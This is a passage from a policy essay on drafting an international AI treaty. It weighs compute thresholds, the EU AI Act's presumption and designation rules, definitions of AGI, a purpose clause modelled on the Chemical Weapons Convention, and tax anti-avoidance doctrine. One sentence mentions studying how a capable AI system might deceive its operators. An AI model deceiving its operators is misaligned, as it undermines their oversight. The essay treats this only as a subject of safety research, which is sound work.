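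The committee also doubted the rule for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model under the definition it was considering only after 3 × 10^25 further operations. The committee cited a claim by OpenAI that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (units of text). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and uncertain figures. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a gain in ability, but the comparison suggests that compute is an especially poor measure of what happens after the main training run.

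The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that his concerns included which models it covered. Legislators had removed the equivalence wording in June, so the veto was not a verdict on it, and no court or regulator ever had to apply it. The episode does show that a legislature willing to regulate frontier AI dropped this wording within four months, after industry groups and one of its own committees questioned its clarity.

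### The EU's presumption and designation

The EU AI Act makes capability the legal test and treats compute as evidence of it. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with suitable tools, including benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities. The European Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

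A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore fall under the stricter rules without any decision from the Commission, and its provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission. In practice the provider could hardly know this, because Article 51 gives no score at which capabilities become "high impact". For models below the compute threshold, the law depends mainly on the Commission's power to designate them as having systemic risk.

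The criteria for designation in Annex XIII (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used (or its cost, duration or energy), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) wrote a study of the reach criterion for the Commission's research service, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

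A treaty drafter should borrow from this list selectively. Benchmarks and autonomy concern what a system can do, but parameters, data and compute are inputs, and a clause that relies on them may miss the unusually efficient system it is meant to cover. Reach makes sense in a law about the effects of products on a market, but not in a treaty that must also cover secret projects, which have no registered users.

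*Article 52*, also in the Commission's edition, lets a provider contest the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification. The evidence must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the evidence is not good enough, the classification stands. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that under the Commission's guidelines these arguments should rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

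This arrangement seems the wrong way round for a treaty. A developer above the threshold can argue its case at the start, but Article 52 gives a developer singled out by the Commission no such chance before it is designated. Designation is a matter of judgement, so it is more likely to need correction than the application of a numerical threshold. The developer could presumably go to the EU's courts in the meantime, but a government accused under a treaty may have no court to go to. A treaty that uses designation should allow a prompt reply, perhaps with the system suspended until the technical body decides.

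The AI Act also combines a moving reference with a fixed number. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from others with equivalent impact. A given model is therefore less likely to meet the capability test as newer ones overtake it. The presumption was still set at 10^25 FLOP in the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, so it covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced. Providers of those models can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can amend the threshold.

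There is a reasonable case for a moving test in such a law, since a regulator with limited staff should look first at the newest and least understood systems. The Assembly committee in California argued for one when it suggested that in five years there might be no sense in rigorously testing models that used 10^26 operations if others had used 10^27 to 10^29. But a treaty that treats a certain level of ability as too dangerous to build cannot use a moving test, because systems at that level remain dangerous even after somebody builds a more dangerous one.

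The Commission has had little time to test the designation power. The obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not run evaluations, demand corrections or issue fines until 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A scientific panel of 60 experts is now in place.

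In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, as Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the requests did not imply that anyone had broken the law. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October.

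As of mid-October 2026, there was no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. This is only weak evidence against the clause, because the strongest models are far above that threshold and already covered by the presumption, and the enforcement powers were less than eleven weeks old. But a treaty drafter who copies the EU's wording cannot cite a decision that shows how "equivalent" works below a compute threshold.

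### Definitions of AGI and ASI as legal tests

An absolute description of the forbidden ability would avoid many of these problems if someone could apply it reliably. Four candidate descriptions would require a tester to find out quite different things.

The MIRI draft and *Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It website text define ASI as AI able to plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. The website text calls this an operational definition, but no one could safely test whether a system meets it. Testers might assess a plan on paper, but they cannot let the system try to execute it. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the world's defences, because the same AI might succeed against poor defences and fail against good ones.

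The best argument for this ban is political. It covers no useful product, so a government gives up nothing it could want by accepting it, and it explains why the treaty allows such drastic enforcement. It also works reasonably well against a project that is openly trying to build such a system, because the accuser needs evidence of the aim rather than a test of the result. It is not enough on its own as an equivalent-capability test, but the technical body could list abilities that such an attack would require, such as copying itself to other computers or obtaining money and materials without assistance, and treat a certain combination as enough for the ban to apply. Testers can examine those abilities separately in isolated conditions.

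Miotti defines AGI as AI that is not limited to a narrow field and has "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks." Testers can apply this definition safely by giving the same tasks to people and to the system, and human performance stays roughly constant as a reference. Judges and legislators can also understand the wording, and the definition is broad enough to apply well before any AI system could destroy humanity.

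Some people may say existing models already meet the draft's "human-level" standard. The draft does not state whether "human-level" means an average adult or a specialist, how many tasks make a "wide variety", or whether a system that fails badly at other tasks still qualifies. A leading model might write, translate and program as well as most adults but be unable to manage a project for a month. On a broad reading, every state that allows its use would violate Article II.4 on the day the treaty enters into force. Governments that wanted to keep the model would therefore argue for a narrow reading, which would then also apply to later, more capable systems. An annex could avoid this by naming the tasks, the comparison group (for example, the median working professional) and the share of tasks that a system must match.

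**Aguirre's combination.** Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions can be general without being very autonomous. In his account, combining all three makes a system able to replace people and hard for them to control. This definition is the most helpful to developers because it tells them they can build a powerful system and stay within the law if they leave out one of the three.

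Autonomy, however, is fairly easy to add later. A user can connect a model to tools and run it in a loop that lets it act, observe the result and act again. If testers judge the system as its developer delivered it, the clause won't cover autonomy that users add. Testers could instead include the autonomy that a competent user could add, but then many general and intelligent models will qualify, and developers lose much of the benefit of leaving autonomy out. A drafter would probably have to accept this stricter test for models whose weights (the trained numbers) are public, and could be more lenient where the developer controls every use. In Aguirre's scheme, the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence mainly raises the level of oversight and legal liability, while compute caps set the outright limit.

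*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities worth 10% each: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list draws on a psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

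The definition appeals to drafters because it states which abilities count and how much each counts, so two governments can argue about a particular result instead of the meaning of "human-level". It also shows where a system is weak, which an overall ranking would not. GPT-5 is not AGI by these scores, so a ban set at 100% would not have made it illegal.

The total score in *A Definition of AGI* is a poor measure of danger. A system with no vision, hearing or long-term memory could score at most 70%, even if its reasoning and scientific knowledge were perfect. A developer could therefore keep a dangerous system under a limit of 80% by leaving out those three abilities. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it cannot distinguish AGI from ASI. A treaty could avoid the first problem by using the paper's tests without its definition of AGI, setting separate limits for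 the abilities that matter most, such as reasoning and memory, and ignoring the total.

| Definition | What a tester must establish | Best use in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | That a system could destroy humanity | Stating the final prohibition and banning attempts |
| Miotti | Human-level results on many tasks | A broad ban, once an annex names the tasks and the people |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Deciding which systems need strict oversight |
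| Hendrycks and co-authors | Scores on ten abilities | A source of tests and separate limits |

### A possible wording

A treaty that lets people keep existing models, as the MIRI draft does, complicates the choice of reference. If a laboratory used 10^23 FLOP to build a new model no better than the existing ones, the model itself would add little danger. Its training method would be a different matter, because the same method with ten times the compute would still be within the cap and might produce something much more capable. This suggests a review for systems that match the forbidden class and a ban only for those that surpass everything already in use. For example:

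> (1) No Party shall permit the development, possession, transfer or use of an AI system more capable than the systems listed in Annex A, however much computation was used. (2) A developer who could reasonably expect a system to be as capable as those trained with 10^24 FLOP by the methods of 1 January 2026, as measured in Annex B, shall obtain the Technical Body's approval before training it. (3) A developer who discovers such capability only after training shall suspend use of the system and report it within fourteen days. A developer who does so has not breached (2). (4) The Technical Body may add tests to the Annexes, but only the Parties may raise the level of capability that the Annexes permit.

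Annex A would list the strongest models in lawful use when the treaty begins, and Annex B would give the scores of a sample of models trained near the cap. The technical body would keep copies of the models in both annexes so it could run new tests on them. Paragraph 1 needs a rule for mixed results, since a new system may be better than every listed model at one thing and worse at most others. The simplest rule would require a higher overall score, and would send any system that exceeds the listed models on a dangerous ability to the technical body for review.

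This wording would cover a laboratory that finds a much better algorithm in good faith, which a cap alone would not. It would also cover a distilled model, because it applies regardless of whose compute produced the ability. It would not cover a specialised system if no test in the Annexes measures the danger that system poses. It would also require a good deal more inspection, because a system trained with less than 10^22 FLOP could fall under either paragraph 1 or paragraph 2, while the MIRI draft does not require anyone to report such a run.

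## Writing a purpose clause on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention

A purpose clause, unlike a test of equivalent capability, can apply before there is any system to measure. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. Its drafters had a problem much like the one a compute cap creates. Any list of banned chemicals would have left out those not yet invented, and many poisons are also ordinary industrial goods. They therefore banned toxic chemicals according to their intended use, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

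### How the criterion works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons administers the treaty, and the OPCW also publishes its text. Under Article II.1(a), toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Article II.2 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Article II.9 lists the permitted purposes:

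- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with a poisonous propellant;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity held fit that purpose. A laboratory that keeps a few milligrams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks meets both conditions. If it kept five tonnes, it would fail the second, even if its director meant to use the sarin only for testing gas masks. Some national laws merge the two conditions. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, treats type and quantity as something to take into account when deciding what a person intended. The difference is small for sarin, because nobody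 would believe that five tonnes were meant for testing gas masks, but it is important for AI.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), an OPCW background paper for a United Nations conference, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 for those with some legitimate uses but no large commercial production, and Schedule 3 for those that industry makes in bulk. The schedules determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 chemicals also face extra restrictions, but a chemical does not have to be on a schedule to be a weapon.

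Article VI, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's page *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, requires each state to ensure that all toxic chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. But inspection covers only scheduled chemicals, the facilities connected with them and certain other plants. Chlorine, for example, is not listed as a chemical weapon, but *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* points out that the Convention still forbids the use of any toxic chemical purely to harm people.

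A compute cap, like a schedule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, specifies what inspectors should count. A purpose clause could back up the cap in the same way that the convention's general purpose criterion backs up its schedules.

### Chlorine, Novichok and tear gas

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of the chemical agents it declared. Nobody could have demanded that Syria give up all its chlorine, because water-treatment plants need it and it is on none of the Convention's schedules. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded in 2016 that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine on the towns of Talmenes and Sarmin. In 2023 the OPCW's own investigators attributed the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, to the Syrian air force. They could call the chlorine a chemical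 weapon without amending the schedules, because dropping it on a town is not a purpose the Convention permits.

The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were also missing from the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter. The agent was already illegal under Article II.1(a). The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, with effect from June 2020. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a compound that the OPCW found was similar to the newly listed agents but not on the list. Within three months of taking effect, the updated list had missed a new variant that the general purpose criterion still covered.

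These cases are good evidence that a purpose clause can prevent legal loopholes, but much weaker evidence that it can stop people from making what it forbids, because in each case the chemical's purpose became obvious when somebody used it on people. The OPCW paper reports that the former Syrian authorities kept trying to mislead inspectors about the extent of their secret programme. If Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence could be fatal, a clause for AI would have to work at the preparation stage, when there is less evidence of purpose.

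The purpose criterion depends heavily on visible circumstances, as tear gas shows. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared possessing riot control agents, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). That same year, two laboratories found one of these agents, CS, in a grenade shell and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. Police may use CS against a riot, but another article of the Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. An investigator can usually distinguish these uses because a riot looks different from a battlefield. The purpose of an AI training run may be harder to identify, since a run for a medical assistant and one for a more general system may use the same building, the same chips and much of the same code.

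### Why inspectors still follow lists

Although the ban covers every toxic chemical, routine inspection concentrates on the listed ones. The OPCW report gives these figures for 2024:

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

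Most inspections go to unscheduled plants, but there are so many of these plants that each is inspected on average about once every 32 years. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024. At the parties' 2025 conference, India (2025) noted that only 210 were planned for 2026 and urged a return to 241 in 2027. Even if the OPCW made 41 more inspections than in 2024, all at unscheduled plants, the average interval would still be about 25 years.

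The lists also affect what inspectors look for. At an unscheduled plant, the Convention's verification rules require them to check that activities match the declaration and, in particular, that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They took samples at only six of the 200 sites in 2024. A plant must be declared once it makes 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Chlorine is not an organic chemical, so a plant that makes only chlorine does not have to be declared under this rule.

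A chemist can test a sample for sarin, but the test can't show what its maker intended to do with it, and governments did not want foreign inspectors searching their factories for evidence of intent. Article VI requires inspectors to avoid undue intrusion and the parties to avoid hampering economic development. Any state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but according to the OPCW paper, no state has ever done so.

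*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the Convention as a model for AI and argues that it works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use and production is easy to conceal. This claim has some merit for scheduled chemicals, since inspectors know which substances and quantities to look for. For unscheduled chemicals, the low rate of plant inspections and the chlorine attacks in Syria count against it. The paper also treats chemical weapons as having no civilian use and attributes the difficulty to their precursors, but chlorine has civilian uses and can serve as a weapon without further processing.

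An AI treaty that copied only the general purpose criterion would probably repeat this pattern. Developers would know that a small project aimed at superintelligence was illegal, but inspectors would spend their time on the large runs that the treaty requires people to report.

### Who decides what a permitted purpose is

The list of permitted purposes can become a loophole too. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas related to the opioid fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 of the hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement, which Article II.9 permits.

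The wording supports both sides of the dispute that followed. Because Article II.9 refers to law enforcement "including" riot control, the category must be wider than riot control, and a government can argue that it allows police to use stronger chemicals than tear gas. Opponents replied that this reading would let any state develop and stockpile incapacitating weapons by claiming they were for police use. They also pointed out that nobody can control the dose each person receives when a gas fills a room, so a gas meant to sedate people can kill some of them.

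In December 2021 the Convention's parties voted, over Russia's opposition, to adopt an understanding that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote came nineteen years after the Moscow theatre siege. The decision covers only aerosols, so whether the same drugs may be delivered in other ways remains open to argument.

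For AI, safety research is the category most likely to cause this sort of problem. A laboratory may have good reason to want a very capable system so that it can study how the system might deceive its operators, but a laboratory that wanted one for other purposes could give the same reason. National defence would be a worse category because the work would also be secret. Scher and colleagues let their technical body exempt safety evaluations from the cap, subject to a political veto. That seems safer than listing "safety research" as a permitted purpose, which would leave each government to make the initial decision on whether its own laboratories qualified.

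### Bond v. United States

The criterion can also apply much more widely than its drafters intended. The Convention requires each party to apply its prohibitions to people as well as to the government, and the United States Congress did so in 1998 by copying the definitions into criminal law. The statute made it a crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, which it defined as a toxic chemical, unless someone intended it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity were consistent with that purpose. "Toxic chemical" meant any chemical that could kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

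Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant and that Bond's husband was the father. Bond took an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought potassium dichromate, which photographers use in printing, on Amazon. Over several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob, apparently hoping to give her a rash. Both chemicals can be lethal in sufficient doses, but they were easy to see and Haynes usually avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb.

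Haynes complained repeatedly to the local police, with little result. Federal postal inspectors installed cameras and filmed Bond stealing mail and putting chemicals into the car's exhaust pipe. Prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The wording of the statute gave them a strong case, because the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

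In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the chemical-weapons conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that American states normally prosecute local assaults, and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to take over such cases. He found no clear statement in such a broad definition, especially since nobody would ordinarily call what Bond did chemical warfare. He noted that, on the government's reading, the detergent under a kitchen sink could be a chemical weapon. He read the statute as excluding her crime but still covering assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering.

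Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond and would have struck down that application as beyond Congress's powers. He complained that the majority had made a broad law unintelligible as well. His complaint was fair, because after the decision a reader could no longer learn from the text which poisonings were federal chemical-weapons crimes. The majority's result is still more sensible for someone in Bond's position, who would otherwise have served a sentence under a law meant for weapons of mass destruction.

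The decision interpreted an American statute and did not change the Convention. Its reasoning also relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states, so a court in a country without that division might have upheld the conviction. A drafter should not count on judges to narrow a purpose clause. When governments turn a treaty into criminal law, its definitions apply to people who had no part in negotiating it. A treaty meant to exclude small cases should do so in its text.

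### Adapting the criterion to AI

Miotti's draft and Scher and colleagues' draft both borrow from the Convention, but neither applies its general purpose criterion to training. The MIRI draft's ban on seeking superintelligence is a purpose clause, but it lacks the Convention's list of permitted purposes and its test of types and quantities.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) comes closer to proposing the transfer, although it argues from the law of armed conflict in general. It observes that states review new weapons by their effects as well as their physical form, and recommends regulating AI by "intended use and foreseeable effects" rather than by the hardware used for training. It objects that compute limits can miss an AI system that someone has turned into a weapon and burden harmless ones. That objection is reasonable, but the Convention uses a purpose test alongside its lists, and an AI treaty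 that gave up its compute cap would lose the part that inspectors can most easily check.

To copy the whole criterion, a drafter needs a counterpart for each element. Any work on training a general-purpose AI system might take the place of toxic chemicals. Permitted purposes could include medicine, science, industry, teaching and running existing models. The condition on types and quantities would become a requirement that the kind and scale of the work fit the developer's stated purpose.

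Suppose that a hospital group says it is training a system to read chest X-rays. Inspectors could examine four things.

Perhaps 10^20 FLOP of compute would be enough for the X-ray system. If the group uses 5 × 10^21, it is still below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold but would need to explain the excess. Compute is easy to measure, but while using too much can suggest a prohibited purpose, using little doesn't show a permitted one. More sarin is always more dangerous than less, whereas the AI project that a backstop most needs to cover is one that has found out how to manage with very little compute, and the amount it used would look innocent.

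**Data.** X-rays and medical reports fit the stated purpose, but the hospital would need a reason to include millions of pages of mathematics, computer code and general web text. Broad training data is common in ordinary AI work because a model usually needs general knowledge of language before it can do a specialised job well. But if a treaty keeps existing models legal, the hospital could take one and train it further on its own images. Training a broad new model from scratch would then be more suspicious than it is now.

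Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. It would be odd to find thirty of them working in a hospital's imaging department. But a treaty of this kind would put many such people out of work, and they would need other jobs. Inspectors should treat their presence as a reason to ask questions, not as evidence of a breach.

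**Generality of training** is probably the best of the four kinds of evidence. Developers choose what to measure during training and keep working until the measurements improve. A team that wants a good X-ray reader tracks missed tumours. If its internal targets are instead scores in programming, mathematics and planning, it is trying to build something else, even if it has told inspectors otherwise. This evidence can reveal a project that uses little compute, although a developer who expects an inspection may keep a second set of targets to show inspectors.

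Another of the Convention's tests would be of little use in a ban on general AI capability. A plant can count as a weapons production facility if it makes an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country. Inspectors can apply this test by looking at demand, without investigating motives. The equivalent test for AI would be whether anybody has a lawful use for a more capable general system, and somebody nearly always would. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes AI as an enabling technology with countless nonmilitary uses. The paper is about military AI, but the difficulty is greater for a ban on general capability, because a general system is by definition useful for many tasks.

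### Developers who mean well

A treaty that banned AI development "intended to cause mass harm" would usefully apply to a terrorist who trained a model to design pathogens, but not to a company that built a superintelligence to cure cancer and lost control of it. People who make nerve agents for an army know that the agents are for killing, whereas the people who build the most capable AI systems mostly say, and many clearly believe, that they are doing good. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

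Copying the Convention's list of permitted purposes would make this worse. The list covers medical research, so the company could claim that the treaty expressly allowed its project to cure cancer.

*The LLM Mirage* partly answers this by referring to foreseeable effects. A disaster can be foreseeable even if the developer does not want it, and courts often judge people by what a reasonable person would have expected. But informed people disagree about what to expect. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A tribunal would have to decide whether a disaster that most respondents thought less than 10% likely was foreseeable, and how close the developer expected its AI to come to that level of ability. When they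 write the treaty, governments should settle whether such a disaster is foreseeable, since that is much the same question as whether to have a treaty.

### Researchers who want better general systems

A drafter can avoid the problem of good motives by forbidding an aim that developers openly admit, such as advancing the general capability of AI. Companies publish their test scores and advertise each improvement, so the aim would be fairly easy to prove in many cases.

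The clause would also cover a large part of computer science. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 people. Many of them work on making models learn faster, use less memory or handle longer documents, and progress in any of these areas can make general systems more capable. A doctoral student who finds a better way to remove duplicate pages from training data wants better general models, which is exactly the purpose the clause would forbid. The problem is the same as in Bond's case, but a prosecutor could satisfy the words of the law more easily because the student would state the aim on the first page of the thesis.

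Scher and colleagues limit their Article VIII by the size of the advance and exempt research on specific applications. A drafter could narrow a purpose clause in the same way, but an exemption that depends only on the researcher's aim would have let through the transformer, the design behind today's general-purpose language models. A team at Google introduced it in a 2017 paper, mainly as a way to translate between languages. Translation is an ordinary commercial application, so the team would have qualified for the exemption without hiding any plan to build general intelligence.

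### Capabilities that nobody intended

The transformer's inventors meant to build the architecture that later became important, but developers can also produce a capability they never intended. A team might change its training method to save electricity and find that the finished model plans and reasons much better than anything in lawful use. Until then, the team had not aimed to cause harm or to advance general capability, so a purpose clause gives no ground for calling its work a breach.

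Under the Convention, a plant does not count as a chemical weapons production facility merely because a Schedule 1 chemical forms there as an unavoidable by-product, provided that the chemical makes up no more than 3% of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. A percentage limit would not make sense for AI, since an accidental capability is either present in a model or not, but similarly protecting developers who disclose such capabilities would work well.

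Intent also becomes relevant again once the developers know what they have, because they then decide whether to keep the model, copy it, sell it or report it. A purpose clause can therefore govern what happens after an accident, as long as it covers retention and use as well as development. No rule about purposes can address the remaining danger that the first system causes harm before anyone understands it.

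### Inferring purpose from objective signs

A defender of purpose clauses can reply that courts routinely infer intent from what people buy, write, hide and do, and that the Convention's test of types and quantities was designed to make such findings easier. By this reasoning, a project that trains on broad data, tests for general abilities and conceals its chips is pursuing general capability, even if its director says it is only for cancer research.

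Using objective signs to infer intent works well against a developer who lies. It does not help with a sincere developer if the signs are only evidence of intent, as in the British statute. Inspectors would correctly infer that the company wanted a powerful general system in order to cure cancer, which is the purpose the company itself would state. The Chemical Weapons Convention's own structure is much better for AI, because it makes a fitting type and scale a separate condition. The company then breaches the clause if it does work of a type and scale that its permitted purpose does not require, however good its intentions.

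That version is only partly a purpose clause. It also limits the kind and scale of training, and the limit varies with the stated use instead of being the same number for everyone. There is nothing wrong with that, but the parties should understand that it would let inspectors decide how general a medical or industrial system needs to be.

A clause that uses the separate condition, and takes account of optimists, students and accidents, might read:

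> (1) No Party shall permit the training of a general-purpose AI system unless the training is for a permitted purpose and its kind and scale are consistent with that purpose. (2) Permitted purposes are medical, scientific, industrial and educational applications, and the operation and repair of systems in lawful use. The Technical Body may approve individual projects for other purposes, including safety research. (3) Exceeding the general capability of the systems listed in Annex A is not a permitted purpose, whatever benefit the developer expects. (4) A developer who unintentionally exceeds that capability shall suspend use of the system and report it within fourteen days. Keeping or using the system after that without approval is a breach. (5) Parties need not impose criminal penalties for training that uses less than 10^20 FLOP.

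Annex A is the list of existing models used in the equivalent-capability clause. Paragraph 3 covers a company that is trying to build a superintelligence to cure cancer, even if it hasn't yet succeeded. Covering such attempts is the main thing the purpose clause adds to a compute cap and a test of finished systems. The clause also doesn't require proof that anyone intended harm.

The clause covers training but not research in general, so the student with the duplicate pages can publish her method. If someone else then used it to train a forbidden system, the clause would apply to that person, not to her. A treaty meant to stop the method from spreading needs a separate limit on research, with the drawbacks that such a limit brings.

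The exemption in paragraph 5 is there because of Bond. By Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 chip takes about 27 hours to perform 10^20 operations, so most coursework would fall below that level. The exemption removes only the duty to prosecute individuals, so a government would still have to stop a small run aimed at superintelligence. As with any other threshold, the parties would have to lower this one as training became more efficient.

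Paragraph 1 is the hardest part to verify. To compare a project's scale with its purpose, an inspector needs to see its data and internal targets, and the MIRI draft gives this access only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. For small projects that the cap misses, the clause would depend on informers and intelligence gathering unless the parties accepted inspections of ordinary laboratories, much like those that states refused for ordinary chemical plants.

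## Writing an anti-avoidance clause on the model of tax law

Tax law has long used anti-avoidance clauses, because every threshold in a tax code gives people a reason to stay just on the side where they owe less tax. Tax lawyers call a broad clause of this kind a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR).

### Why tax systems add a general rule

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares, but if United Mortgage had sold them and passed on the money, she would have owed tax on a dividend. *Gregory v. Helvering*, a case summary by the law firm Freeman Law, describes what she did instead. On 18 September United Mortgage set up a new company, Averill. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Gregory received all of Averill's shares. Averill closed down within days and handed the Monitor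 shares to her, and she sold them at once. On paper this was a "reorganization" of companies, which the statute taxed more lightly than a dividend.

The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, but she lost on appeal. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that her plan fitted the words of the statute but held that it was not the kind of reorganization the statute was for. Averill had done no other business and was never meant to. The Court also confirmed that people may reduce their taxes, or avoid them altogether, by means the law permits. An AI treaty would need the same distinction, because a developer who trains a smaller model to stay under the cap is doing what the cap is meant to achieve.

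A legislature could try to write better rules instead of an anti-avoidance clause. Detailed rules let taxpayers and the government calculate tax with reasonable accuracy and predictability, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*. But a 2010 report to the US House of Representatives concluded that rules alone cannot efficiently determine the right outcome for every transaction someone might devise.

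Most general rules share four elements:

- an arrangement, which can be a series of steps;
- a benefit, usually less tax than the obvious way of doing the same thing would have cost;
- a purpose of obtaining that benefit;
- a conflict between the benefit and the object of the provision that grants it.

The arrangement and the benefit are usually easy to show. Most disputes are about purpose and object, and national rules differ mainly in how they treat these two elements.

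### The American rule

American judges developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. A transaction that fails either test loses its tax benefit. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, explain that the taxpayer also faces a penalty of 20%, or 40% if they did not adequately disclose the transaction. Taxpayers generally cannot avoid the penalty by showing that they acted in good faith.

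Section 7701(o) doesn't mention the purpose of the provision that the taxpayer used. That purpose bears only on how to interpret the word "relevant", which Congress left to the earlier case law.

The Tenth Circuit's decision in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) depended on that word. The telecommunications group Liberty Global had found what its staff called a "last day of year rule/mismatch" in a 2017 tax law. Its plan to exploit the mismatch, codenamed Project Soy, went through sixteen versions. Over four days in December 2018, three internal steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. The group then sold its stake in a Belgian company to its own British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion, and used the paper earnings to claim a deduction for the whole gain. On appeal, the government did not dispute that the scheme complied with the letter of the tax code. Liberty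 Global admitted that the first three steps had no substantial purpose other than tax.

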